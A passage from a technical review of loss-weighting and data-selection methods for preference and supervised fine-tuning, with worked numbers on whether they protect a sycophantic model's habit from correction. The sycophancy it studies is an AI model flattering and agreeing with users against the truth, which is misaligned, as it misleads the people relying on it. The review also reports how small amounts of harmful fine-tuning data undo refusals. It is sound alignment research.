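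On four models, ConfPO's length-controlled win rate was 0.3 to 2.1 points higher than SimPO's. The raw win rate of one Llama model rose more, from 25.7 to 32.7 percent. A version that trained on the same share of tokens, chosen at random, did worse than SimPO, so using fewer tokens doesn't explain the gain. Training on only the more likely tokens gave little improvement or made the model worse.

These results don't contradict those for WPO, because WPO weights whole pairs and the other method selects tokens within them. A pair can be close to the policy's own style overall even when the preference depends on a few words to which the policy assigns low probability. A developer could give such pairs more weight, as WPO does, without giving less weight to the words that correct the model.

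### Confidence from a separate model

A weight need not come from the policy at all. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, train a small model to score answers on a portion of the human-labelled pairs. This model then labels the remaining pairs, and its confidence sets how much each one counts in training a larger model. If s is the small model's score for an answer, the weight is

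2 · [σ(s(preferred) − s(rejected)) − 0.5]

The weight is 0 when the scores are equal, 0.46 when they differ by 1 and 0.91 when they differ by 3. It does not depend on the larger model's probabilities, so sycophancy in that model cannot lower it. DPO's own factor still applies in addition to this weight.

The small models had at most half a billion parameters, and the larger ones had up to seven billion. Keeping only the 30 percent of pairs on which the small model was most confident worked better than using all the human labels. With the weighting, training with human labels for only 20 percent of the data outperformed ordinary DPO trained on all the human labels. Afzali and colleagues ran each experiment once and measured success by how often a reward model preferred the trained model's response to that of the model before preference tuning.

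Taking the confidence from a separate model protects a correction only if that model rates the corrected answer as better. The small model chooses both the label and the weight, so its confidence always favors the label it chose. If the human raters it learned from tended to reward flattery, it could label flattering answers as preferred with high confidence. The reward model used for evaluation might also favor flattery, and the test would then record an improvement.

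### Leaving out difficult pairs

Gao and colleagues remove the hardest pairs altogether. To measure difficulty, they split the data in half at random, train a model with DPO on each half, and compute each model's DPO loss on the other half. They repeat the split three times and average the results. Their method, Selective DPO, then trains on the easiest part of the data, usually half, in order from easy to hard.

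Discarding the difficult half of UltraFeedback raised the length-controlled win rate from 15.1 to 27.1 percent on Mistral 7B and from 18.2 to 24.9 percent on Llama 3 8B. Training on the easy pairs in random order worked about as well, so the order contributed little. The remaining question is why the difficult pairs do harm, because a developer should drop mislabelled pairs but keep those that could correct a model's bad habit.

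Gao and colleagues doubt that label noise is the main cause. On a smaller dataset of about 7,000 pairs, they reversed the labels of the hardest 40 percent, and performance still dropped when training reached those pairs. This test is weak because, if a quarter of those labels were wrong, reversing all of them would leave three quarters wrong. A second test, which reversed only the labels that a reward model flagged as wrong, raised the win rates by less than a point. But at least two of the three hardest pairs they print look mislabelled. In one, the user asks for punctuation and the preferred answer adds an unrequested travel description.

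*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) measures how well a policy's own margins identify bad labels by reversing some labels at random. The method uses the margins of an already trained policy to estimate which labels are unreliable. Between 26 and 51 percent of its correction fell on pairs with reversed labels, 1.7 to 2.6 times what chance would give, and the rest fell on pairs with correct labels. A rival method that spread its correction evenly over good and bad labels had almost the same average win rate, 54.0 percent against 54.1, so the gain may not come from accurate targeting. Random reversals should also be easier to detect than errors that follow a pattern.

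Gao and colleagues favour lack of capacity as the explanation. They trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes and estimated the best share of the data to keep, which rose from 64 percent for the 3-billion-parameter model to 81 percent for the 14-billion-parameter model. The pairs near the cutoff for Mistral involve long additions and a translation from Japanese to Filipino, which seem hard for a small model. Telling a user that Sydney isn't the capital of Australia takes no comparable skill, so if a model fails to learn that correction, lack of capacity can't be the reason.

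None of these tests isolates a contrary disposition. The difficulty score measures whether training on other pairs moves the policy the right way on this one. It doesn't directly measure how strongly the starting model prefers the rejected answer, because DPO's loss counts movement from the reference model. If corrections are common in the data, training on half of them should help with the other half, so they could score as easy even for a very sycophantic model. But if nine labels in ten reward agreement, the corrections could have high losses, as in the earlier example of 100 conversations, and the filter would delete them. Unlike the original form of self-paced learning, Selective DPO never brings the excluded pairs back.

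The filter can lower scores on other benchmarks. Mistral's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, was 14.5 percent after Selective DPO and 30.4 percent after DPO. Keeping 60 percent of the pairs instead of 50 raised it to 28.6 percent. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the missing mathematics examples and partly to correct answers in the wrong format. On TruthfulQA, the standard filter scored one to two points below DPO on three of four models and above it on Qwen. The version that kept 60 percent beat DPO on Mistral, 57.2 to 53.1, so the effect on truthfulness depends on the cutoff.

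Another selection method does nearly the opposite. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) also ranks pairs by the gap between DPO's implicit rewards for the two answers, but keeps those with a small gap because they produce stronger gradients. Neither ranking shows why a pair is difficult. One way to find out would be to give one of two otherwise identical models a sycophantic habit and compare their difficulty scores. If a pair were hard only for the sycophantic model, the habit would be the cause, since the labels and model size would be the same for both.

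## Fine-tuning that scales each token's loss by its predicted probability

Preference methods need both a preferred and a rejected answer. Developers who have only demonstrations use supervised fine-tuning, where several recent rules also give less weight to improbable targets. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduced Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), a one-line change to ordinary fine-tuning that multiplies the loss on each token by the probability the model currently gives that token.

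### Ordinary fine-tuning rewritten as reinforcement learning

The argument for DFT compares fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 only when it reproduces the demonstration exactly. If it gives the demonstration a probability π, it succeeds in a share π of its attempts, so each success has to count 1/π times for the average update to match ordinary fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues see this factor as a flaw in the implied reward, because it becomes huge when the demonstration is improbable, and they blame it for unstable training and poor generalization. DFT cancels it by multiplying by the probability. They apply the correction token by token, since the probability of a whole answer is too small to use:

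loss = −Σ sg(pₜ) log pₜ

Here pₜ is the target probability of token t, and sg means the program treats the factor as a constant when computing the gradient. DFT pushes the target's logit by p(1 − p), just as the loss 1 − p does, so it is self-shielding in the same way.

However, the factor 1/π only makes up for how rarely the model would write the demonstration. It doesn't make the ordinary update large, since the push on the target's logit never exceeds 1. DFT removes this compensation. Its update is the average update from a reinforcement learning run that rewards the target token, which barely changes a model that produces the token once in a thousand attempts.

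DFT discounts improbable targets even more heavily than generalized cross-entropy, a loss in the same family, which Learning from Failure used to make networks biased on purpose. When the target's probability is 0.001, DFT's gradient is about an eighth as strong as generalized cross-entropy's.

DFT nevertheless works well in mathematics. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 100,000 worked solutions. Across five benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 15.9 percent before training, 18.0 percent after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.6 percent after DFT. Weighting whole answers by the geometric mean of their token probabilities, as WPO does, gave only 17.2 percent, so weighting helped in mathematics only when it reduced the loss on individual improbable tokens.

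Bad labels explain only part of the gain. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues sampled answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter model itself and kept about 140,000 whose results a program had verified. The model averaged 24.0 percent after ordinary fine-tuning on these answers and 35.4 percent after DFT. DFT did better even though the answers contained few errors and no phrasing from another source. It probably also helps by sharpening the model's predictions. After DFT, more of the training tokens had very high or very low probabilities. The tests sampled answers according to the model's probabilities, so a sharper model would pick unlikely tokens less often. This helps if the model's preferred continuation is usually right, but sharpening a sycophantic model would make it agree more often.

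After fine-tuning, the tokens with the lowest probabilities were mostly punctuation and words such as "the" and "let". Wu and colleagues suggest that a model needn't fit words that carry little meaning. A correction often opens with a word such as "Actually", which looks just as unimportant but commits the model to disagreeing.

### From familiar to unfamiliar tasks

Li and colleagues tested when such discounts help, using eight starting models and 27 benchmarks in seven domains. They arranged tasks along what they call the model-capability continuum, according to how well pretraining had prepared the model. Their numerical measure is the average target probability on the training data before fine-tuning. The table gives average accuracy in percent, except for the puzzles, where it gives the share of exactly correct answers:

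| Task and starting model | Average target probability | Before training | Log-likelihood | Loss 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 20.2 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.80 | 15.0 | 17.0 | 32.8 |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.56 | 18.6 | 35.1 | 35.0 |
| Medicine, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.53 | 21.9 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Figfont puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.07 | 0 | 35.2 | 0 |

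On Figfont puzzles, which use ordinary characters to draw large letters, training with the loss 1 − p did worse than no training. It lowered a measure of how closely the answers resembled the correct strings from 44.9 to 10.2, while log-likelihood raised it to 82.5. But the other three models hardly learned the puzzles under either loss. When Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B in *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence*, log-likelihood reached only 0.8 percent and 1 − p again scored zero. The evidence that 1 − p fails on these puzzles is therefore stronger than the evidence for how far it trails log-likelihood.

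The evidence is more consistent in seven languages with little pretraining text, including Yoruba and Nepali. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 16.1 percent with log-likelihood and 11.5 percent with the loss 1 − p, and Qwen2.5-7B averaged 16.2 and 13.3 percent, respectively.

Li and colleagues ranked the training tokens by the probability the starting model assigned them, then trained on different slices to find which tokens hurt performance in mathematics. Training on only the most probable tenth beat ordinary fine-tuning on all tokens with each of the three losses they tried. Training on improbable tokens sharply reduced accuracy, and the least probable tenth accounted for most of the drop when the loss was log-likelihood.

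The same kind of test gave the opposite result on medical questions. *PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama 2 7B on either the more probable or the less probable half of the tokens, again ranked by the starting model. Accuracy was 31.4 percent before training, 33.4 after ordinary fine-tuning, 30.6 after training on the more probable half, and 35.7 after training on the less probable half. Improbable tokens may be the main content of a medical answer but dispensable wording in a mathematical solution. Similarly, *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that in biomedical articles, 61 percent of low-confidence tokens in long runs were biomedical terms, compared with 12.5 percent of scattered ones.

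Li and colleagues also compared the losses on general instruction-following, using about 140,000 examples. On AlpacaEval 2, after adjusting for length, the model trained with 1 − p beat the one trained with log-likelihood 41.0 percent of the time at 3 billion parameters, 49.6 percent at 7 billion and 57.5 percent at 14 billion. They attribute the trend to the larger models' stronger priors. But the learning rate was 50 times higher for the smallest model than for the largest, and the batch size also differed, so model size may not fully explain the trend. If stronger priors are the cause, developers will have more reason to use such losses as models improve, including on the conversational data that teaches a model how to treat its users.

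### A theorem that relies on wrong labels

Li and colleagues support these results with a theorem about the first instant of training. In a simplified setting, it compares how quickly two losses, log-likelihood and 1 − p, raise the chance that a token drawn from the model is correct. Log-likelihood is faster for an unfamiliar task, where the theorem assumes that the model gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. The loss 1 − p is faster for a familiar task, where the theorem assumes that the probabilities of the true token and the token in the data usually add up to at least 0.55.

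The full version of the theorem adds the condition that enough of the training labels are wrong. In the proof, the model learns faster with log-likelihood wherever the label is right, however strong its prior. The loss 1 − p does better only where the label is wrong, because the model learns the error more slowly. A valid correction of a sycophantic answer is a right label, so the theorem gives no reason to give it less weight.

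### A strong prior that is wrong

The continuum measures only the probability of the target, so it places a model with no strong prediction at the same end as one that confidently predicts something else. Wang, Liu and colleagues also tracked the sum of squared probabilities, the measure of certainty that WPO's calibration uses. At the start of training, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.65 in mathematics but about 0.05 on the puzzles, which is the value for 20 equally likely tokens. The most sycophantic Sydney model is at 0.998. The puzzles therefore mostly tested a model with no strong prior, which differs from a model with an entrenched disposition, whose prior is strong and wrong.

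Averaging target probabilities over the data can also hide the problem. Li and colleagues suggest that developers measure these probabilities before choosing a loss, and consider one like 1 − p if the task is well represented in pretraining. If the first token of a fifty-token correction has a probability of 0.001 and the rest average 0.8, the mean is 0.78, about the same as for the mathematics data. A developer following this advice could choose a loss that gives almost no weight to the only token the model needs to learn. Li and colleagues' warning about confident hallucinations applies here.

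Two experiments come close to testing what happens when a model starts out confident in a wrong answer. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on Natural Questions, a set of factual queries from real users. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 31.2 to 36.6 percent, but DFT lowered it to 30.1. They conclude that DFT "tends to reinforce the model's existing beliefs" and may hinder learning where the model lacks knowledge.

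Li and colleagues used OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions with reliable labels. Qwen2.5-7B answered 81.0 percent correctly before training, 91.0 percent after log-likelihood training and 86.2 percent after training with the loss 1 − p. Log-likelihood training removed just over half of the model's errors, and the loss 1 − p removed about a quarter. The gap was smaller for the 14-billion-parameter model, which scored 95.0 percent with log-likelihood training and 93.4 percent with the loss 1 − p. Both experiments mix confident mistakes with questions on which the model was unsure. Sorting the questions by the starting model's confidence in its wrong answers would show which kind caused the shortfall.

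The second half of the OpenBookQA experiment provides indirect evidence. Li and colleagues corrupted some of the training labels, and the 7-billion-parameter model fell to 27.2 percent when trained with log-likelihood but still scored 85.0 percent with the loss 1 − p. They describe the corruption as small, so it is surprising that the log-likelihood score fell almost to the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. Still, the loss 1 − p clearly gave the bad labels little influence, and it would give equally little direct weight to a correct label that contradicted a confident mistake.

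The two cases can turn out differently because their data differ. In the noisy experiment, the correct labels supported what the model already favoured. In a dataset of corrections, the effects of the milder ones would carry over and work against the habit.

### Weights from a frozen starting model

DFT computes its loss weights from the model being trained, so each update changes the later weights. Wang, Salzmann and colleagues trained a model with DFT on 10,000 medical questions and tracked the probabilities of the tokens in 64 answers it hadn't trained on. They divided these tokens into five groups by their probability under the starting model. Probabilities rose close to 1 in the groups that started high and fell toward zero in the lowest group.

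Their method, PriFT, stops this loop by taking the weights from a frozen copy of the model made before fine-tuning. One version, PriFT-prob, multiplies each token's loss by the frozen copy's probability for that token. The other, PriFT-mass, adds up the frozen copy's probabilities for the target token and all other tokens that are no more likely, then keeps the target if the sum is at least 0.5 and drops it otherwise.

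On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy over 16 attempts per problem was 35.9 percent with DFT, 39.7 with PriFT-prob and 40.7 with PriFT-mass. Before training, the model solved 64.1 percent of problems at least once in 16 attempts. DFT lowered that share to 53.9 percent, while PriFT-prob raised it to 68.6. DFT had made the model more reliable on its most likely lines of reasoning but less likely to find others. PriFT-prob, which uses a frozen set of weights, avoided that decline.

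Freezing the loss weights makes direct correction of an entrenched habit even slower, though. DFT's weight on the Sydney correction grows as the correction becomes more likely, while PriFT-prob's stays at the starting probability. By the earlier rough calculation, a correction that starts at a probability of 0.001 takes about eight times as many steps to reach even odds under PriFT-prob as under DFT. PriFT-mass drops the correction in all three versions of the Sydney model and, because its selection is fixed, never restores it. Only spillover from other tokens could then change the model's behaviour. Both versions of PriFT end the self-reinforcing loop by basing the fixed weights on the starting model's predictions, including its mistaken ones.

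Wang, Salzmann and colleagues use "pretrained" for whatever checkpoint precedes fine-tuning, which may be a chat model that is already sycophantic. The loss weights could come from a checkpoint from before the model became sycophantic, provided that checkpoint gives the correction a higher probability. The researchers tested loss weights from other models, but only for mathematical ability. Weights from a specialized mathematics model slightly improved the training of a general model, but weights from a larger mathematics model didn't help a smaller one.

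### Floors, cutoffs and weights that use entropy

Other rules change how the weight depends on probability. *ProFit* drops tokens whose probability is below a threshold, so a correction to an entrenched behavior isn't trained directly unless spillover from other training first raises its probability above the threshold. *GFT* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) weights a token by its probability below a cutoff and by 1 above it, so a correction gets full weight only after it has become fairly likely.

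A floor on the weight does more to correct an entrenched habit. TALR, one of the rules that Wang, Salzmann and colleagues compare, keeps the weight at or above a set minimum. With a floor of 0.1, the push on the Sydney correction is 0.09, 0.099 and 0.1 in the three versions, so it no longer shrinks as the habit gets stronger. In the same comparison, TALR averaged 36.7 percent on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, slightly above DFT, and 35.1 percent on Qwen3-8B-Base, slightly below DFT's 36.4. A floor may therefore preserve most of the benefit in mathematics, depending on where a developer sets it.

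Tang and colleagues weight each token's loss by its probability divided by the average probability in a window of up to 256 tokens around it. A token with a probability of 0.10 gets a weight of 0.50 where the average is 0.20, but 0.115 where it is 0.87. Tokens in long stretches of unfamiliar material therefore keep more of their weight. In predicting how cells respond to chemicals, a 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.70 with their full method, 0.56 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.49 with DFT. However, the first word of a fluent correction is an improbable token surrounded by probable ones, so it gets very little weight, about 0.0013 in the fifty-token example. A second factor, which favours examples containing a difficult stretch, then cuts the weight of the whole answer to about a fifth.

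Wang, Liu and colleagues proposed DEFT, which sets the exponent α separately for each token, as the sum of the model's squared probabilities. If a thousand tokens are equally likely, α is 0.001 and the target keeps over 99 percent of its ordinary weight. If the model is nearly certain of a different token, α is close to 1 and the rule behaves like DFT. DEFT therefore restores the target's weight when the model's probability is spread over many tokens, but it corrects confident mistakes as weakly as DFT does.

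An alternative in the same paper, based on the Cayley transform, calculates α from the target probability alone. It keeps at least 88 percent of the ordinary weight at every probability, so it barely weakens any correction. It still scored 26.0 percent in mathematics on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, compared with 16.8 for log-likelihood and 32.1 for the loss 1 − p. If this result holds up, much of the benefit doesn't require discounting improbable targets. But the gain is surprisingly large for such a small change in the weights, and the formula alone doesn't explain it.

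Yu, Wei and colleagues (*Probability-Entropy Calibration*, 2026) use entropy in the opposite way from DEFT. Their method, RankTuner, compares the target's rank among the model's predictions with the rank expected from how spread out those predictions are. It gives more weight to a target that ranks low where the model is certain, because they consider such errors the most important to fix. They also multiply the weight by the target probability for mathematics, as DFT does, but not for general fine-tuning.

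The table applies these rules to the Sydney model, with a vocabulary of two. The last column gives the approximate number of steps to even odds when the correction starts at 0.001:

| Rule | Push at 0.1 | Push at 0.01 | Push at 0.001 | Steps from 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 400 |
| DFT | 0.09 | 0.0099 | 0.0010 | 51,000 |
| PriFT-prob | 0.09 | 0.0099 | 0.0010 | 400,000 |
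| PriFT-mass | 0 | 0 | 0 | never |
| DFT with a floor of 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.099 | 0.10 | 3,100 |
| DEFT | 0.14 | 0.011 | 0.0010 | 48,000 |
| Cayley version | 0.85 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 420 |
| RankTuner, mathematics | 0.22 | 0.062 | 0.016 | 5,500 |
| RankTuner, general | 2.2 | 6.2 | 15.6 | 150 |

RankTuner's general setting reverses self-shielding, while its mathematics setting only weakens it. With the mathematics setting, RankTuner roughly matched DFT's single-attempt accuracy on most of the mathematics benchmarks and solved more problems within 16 attempts. It also generalized better to ARC-C, a set of science questions, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 53.6 percent after RankTuner, 42.3 percent after ordinary fine-tuning and 26.5 percent after DFT. In the same experiments, OverTone, which emphasizes improbable targets, scored below ordinary fine-tuning on most of the mathematics benchmarks. RankTuner's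 general setting would suit correcting sycophancy, but it would also give very high weight to any wrong label that contradicts a confident model.

In *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) leave the training loss unchanged. They fine-tune in the ordinary way, then freeze the learned change and train small gates that can strengthen, weaken or reverse it in different parts of the network. The gates are trained only to make the model's predictions more certain. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, this method averaged 37.8 percent, about five points above DFT. They show that, in a choice between two answers, the method strengthens helpful changes only if the model already favours the right answer, and weakens them if it favours the wrong one. If ordinary fine-tuning has raised the probability of the Sydney correction from 0.001 to 0.4, the gates would tend to undo that progress,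 but at 0.6 they would tend to reinforce it.

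## Fine-tuning that spares tokens on which the model is certain

Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) gives an improbable target little weight even if the model has no strong preference for another token. Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning (EAFT), which Diao and colleagues introduced in January 2026, bases the weight on the model's certainty instead. An improbable target keeps its full weight if the model spreads its probability over many tokens, but causes almost no update if the model is nearly certain of a different token. This is meant to prevent forgetting, the loss of existing abilities during fine-tuning.

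### The entropy gate

To weaken the push from confident conflicts, the tokens with both low target probability and low entropy, EAFT multiplies the log-likelihood loss on every token by a gate:

gate = entropy of the 20 most likely tokens / ln 20

Since ln 20 is about 3.0, the gate is 1 when 20 tokens are equally likely and close to 0 when the model is sure of one. Multiplying the gate by 1 − p gives the push on the Sydney correction. The last column uses the same rough calculation as earlier sections:

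| Target probability | Entropy | Gate | Push | Steps to even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.108 | 0.10 | 860 |
| 0.01 | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.018 | 3,900 |
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 23,000 |

EAFT is therefore self-shielding in this example. The most sycophantic version of the model gets about a thirty-seventh of the push the mildest version gets. Correcting that version takes fewer steps than the 51,000 needed under DFT, but far more than the 400 needed under ordinary fine-tuning.

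With only two possible answers, the target's probability determines the entropy, so entropy adds no information. When that probability is below one half, the two fall together. With more options, a low target probability can occur with high entropy. In the earlier example of a thousand equally likely tokens, the gate is 1, so EAFT trains on the target at full strength while DFT gives it almost no weight.

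EAFT responds to certainty about the next word, but a sycophantic model can be almost certain to agree without being certain which word it will start with. Suppose the model agrees 999 times in a thousand but has ten equally likely ways to begin, such as "Yes", "Right" and "Exactly". The entropy is then about 2.3 and the gate 0.77, so the correction keeps more than three quarters of its ordinary strength.

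### Does overriding confident predictions cause forgetting?

Ordinary fine-tuning can cause severe forgetting. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), it lowered scores for general abilities by 33.2 points on average. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, imitating a teacher's style makes a model forget even when every demonstration is correct, whereas reinforcement learning on the model's own answers does not.

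Diao and colleagues attribute forgetting during fine-tuning to "confident conflicts", which are training tokens that the model considered improbable at positions where it was certain. Demonstrations from outside contain a cluster of these tokens. When a model writes its own training answers, most tokens are either probable or come from positions where the model was unsure. In a pilot experiment, the researchers ignored the loss on tokens that ranked in the bottom 15 percent for both entropy and probability, and forgetting nearly disappeared.

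They then compared EAFT with ordinary fine-tuning on 19,000 mathematics solutions. The general score averages tests of knowledge, instruction-following and Chinese pronoun resolution:

| Model | Mathematics: before | Ordinary | EAFT | General: before | Ordinary | EAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 68.3 | 69.4 | 69.3 | 81.1 | 76.5 | 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 43.8 | 66.5 | 65.5 | 84.8 | 81.6 | 83.7 |
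| GLM4-9B | 34.5 | 40.1 | 39.4 | 76.6 | 70.6 | 72.7 |

On Qwen3-4B, EAFT reduced the general loss from 4.6 points to 1.0 with almost the same mathematics score. But this model learned little mathematics under either method, and more than three quarters of its general loss came from the pronoun test. The 32-billion-parameter model is better evidence that models can learn with EAFT. It gained nearly 22 points in mathematics, about one point less than with ordinary fine-tuning. EAFT also reduced forgetting after training on medical questions and on using software tools.

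None of these experiments tried to correct a bad disposition. A larger model wrote the mathematics solutions, and Diao and colleagues kept only the correct ones. The confident conflicts were largely specific names such as "Jayden", rare technical terms and noise, so a model could ignore most of them without losing much.

In the training curves, ordinary fine-tuning drove the loss on low-entropy conflicts toward zero, while under EAFT it stayed roughly level. Repetition and spillover from other tokens didn't make up for the weight the gate removed. Spillover might help corrections of sycophancy more than it helps arbitrary names, because the corrections share a pattern.

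Diao and colleagues acknowledge the problem, advising against EAFT for correcting outdated facts and saying that it inadvertently protects a model's errors when the model is confidently wrong. Yet in an appendix they present it as an advantage that EAFT lowers the weight on a token if the model becomes overconfident about a hallucination during training. If the demonstration contains the truth at that point, the lower weight protects the hallucination from correction.

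Confident conflicts may also not be the main cause of forgetting, since a model can forget a lot when its training data contains hardly any. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on a million Spanish and English sentence pairs. Its average on eight general benchmarks fell from 66.8 to 55.8 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 57.8 with EAFT. Masking confident conflicts gave 55.0, because there was almost nothing to mask. An average batch had about 2,600 tokens with low probability and about 2,800 with low entropy, but only 0.36 with both.

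A different method, elastic weight consolidation, kept the general average at 65.1. It uses general instruction data to estimate which parameters matter for existing abilities, then penalizes changes to them. Scholz and colleagues argue that EAFT has little effect on forgetting because it limits changes in the model's behaviour only on the translation examples, not on other prompts.

The gradient explanation for EAFT is also weaker than it sounds. Diao and colleagues say that a confident conflict produces a very large gradient and an uncertain prediction a smaller one, but the difference is modest when measured on the logits. For a target with a probability of 0.001, the gradient has a length of 1.41 if one other token has all the remaining probability, and 1.00 if 999 tokens share it equally. The two cases differ more in how the downward push is spread across the other tokens. In a confident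 conflict, it all falls on a single prediction that the model had learned well, which could be why overriding it does damage.

EAFT may fail to correct a sycophantic model's firm habit, but it seems less likely than DFT to make the habit firmer. Yu and colleagues found that DFT sharply reduced the average entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to competition problems, while EAFT raised it slightly.

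### Why developers may want to protect confident behaviour

The rule is most useful when the model's confident behaviour is good. Suppose a model refuses to help with a crime 999 times in a thousand, and a new dataset contains an example of compliance. The probabilities are the same as for the most sycophantic Sydney model, so EAFT cuts the push toward compliance to 0.003 of its full strength. A developer who trusts the model more than the new data would want this.

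Bad data can undo safety training quickly. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,500 ordinary examples and 500 harmful ones. The model's rate of unsafe responses on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 7 percent to about 95 percent. EAFT might prevent some of this damage, but Diao and colleagues measured its effect on knowledge and instruction-following, not refusals.

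A similar argument for EAFT is that it protects the model's knowledge, but this applies only to some facts. *PRISM* (2026) cites controlled studies in which fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts made models hallucinate more. EAFT would reduce the weight on such facts only if the model confidently predicted something else. If the model had no confident prediction, its entropy would be high and EAFT would keep the weight high.

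In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose an explanation for why safety training is so fragile. They treat a language model as a program for compressing text, since better prediction allows shorter encoding. According to their theorem, when a small new dataset is added to the training data, the model's compression of each older dataset changes in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining text is 1,000 times larger than the alignment data, the model's fit to the alignment data changes about 1,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining text. They call the resulting tendency to return to pretrained behaviour elasticity.

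To test it, they fine-tuned models in three stages and saved a copy after each. They then trained earlier copies on answers written by later ones, and later copies on answers written by earlier ones. Training later copies on earlier copies' answers gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, for example 0.159 against 0.202 for Llama 2 7B, though in some cases the losses differed only in the fourth decimal place. The two directions use different texts, so the loss may be lower simply because the earlier copies' answers are easier to predict.

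In another experiment, Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe or positive text, then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more safe or positive examples behaved better before the second round of training but worse by the end of it. Behavior initially worsened faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

The theorem describes a model trained on all the datasets together, but developers train on them one after another, so the newest data can have far more influence than its size suggests. Ji and colleagues also note that the result depends on an assumed distribution of the data, and that they didn't test elasticity across all of pretraining and alignment.

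If elasticity is real, sycophancy learned in pretraining would be hard to correct and would tend to return, and EAFT would weaken the correction further. Sycophancy that came from a small amount of later preference tuning should be easier to remove, unless a rule such as EAFT protects it.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, apply the idea of elasticity to single examples. They suspected that examples with large gradients are the ones that pull a model back toward its pretrained behaviour. To test this, they fine-tuned two chat models on 3,000 of the 15,000 harmless examples in Dolly, a set of instructions and answers, and then made harmful requests. The table gives the percentage that drew an unsafe response:

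| Examples used | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Gradients nearest the median | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| Random | 12.7 | 9.8 |
| Largest gradients | 18.4 | 15.1 |

Their method first drops examples whose loss is more than one standard deviation from the batch average. From the rest, it selects the examples with gradients closest to the median, keeping a fifth of the original batch size. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on four tasks in sequence, the unsafe share averaged 36.7 percent with ordinary fine-tuning and 10.2 percent with selection. Training on every example but limiting the size of each update only reduced it to 31.2 percent. The choice of examples therefore seems to matter more than the size of the updates.

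But the large gradients may have little to do with safety. When Bach and colleagues examined 10,000 Dolly examples, those with the largest gradients had answers averaging 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 in the middle group. Many were classification tasks and short factual questions, to which a chat model would normally give a longer answer. There is only modest evidence that these examples pull the model toward its pretrained state. Gradient size correlated with movement in that direction only in parts of the final layer, with coefficients of 0.18 to 0.41.

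This filter could easily remove corrections of sycophancy. A one-word correction with a probability of 0.001 has a loss of 6.9, well above the 5.2 average of the large-gradient group. A fifty-token correction that starts with the same word and has a probability of 0.8 on every other token has an average loss of 0.36, so the filter might instead drop it as an example the model already knows.

Wang, Shi and colleagues protect only 50 tokens. They compare a chat model with its base version on harmful prompts and pick the tokens whose probability safety training raised most, including "I", "cannot" and "but". During fine-tuning, a penalty keeps the relative probabilities of these tokens close to those in the original chat model. When 10 percent of the fine-tuning data was harmful, the share of unsafe responses on HarmBench was 29.5 percent after training on mathematics and 13.5 percent after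 training on news classification, compared with about 95 percent without the penalty.

Restricting the penalty to the 50 tokens did little by itself, lowering the unsafe share in the news experiment from 73 to 69 percent. Weighting the tokens by importance lowered it to 51.5 percent. The largest reduction, to 10.5 percent, came from partly hiding the harmful prompt from the original model when computing its preferences. Still, a list like this lets a developer protect refusals without protecting every confident habit. It would also restrict some corrections of sycophancy, since these can begin with "I" or "but" too.

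How much protection a model needs depends on the fine-tuning data. When the news examples contained nothing harmful, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of unsafe responses on HarmBench only from 7 to 8 percent. Bach and colleagues found much larger safety losses with harmless data, but they trained on more tasks and at a higher learning rate.

### Reinforcement learning on uncertain tokens only

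Researchers also use entropy to select tokens in reinforcement learning, usually to improve reasoning. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 models on mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. They updated the model only on the 20 percent of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. Compared with training on every token, this raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 66.6 to 70.7 for the 32-billion-parameter model, from 61.4 to 64.4 for the 14-billion model, and from 53.7 to 54.2 for the 8-billion model. Training only on the other 80 percent did much worse than training on every token.

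They explain this by noting that a chain of reasoning can branch at some tokens but not others. Of more than a million tokens generated by Qwen3-8B, over half had an entropy below 0.01, and these mostly completed words or formulas. Only a fifth had an entropy above 0.672. Words that can change the direction of an argument, such as "however", "suppose" and "since", had some of the highest average entropies.

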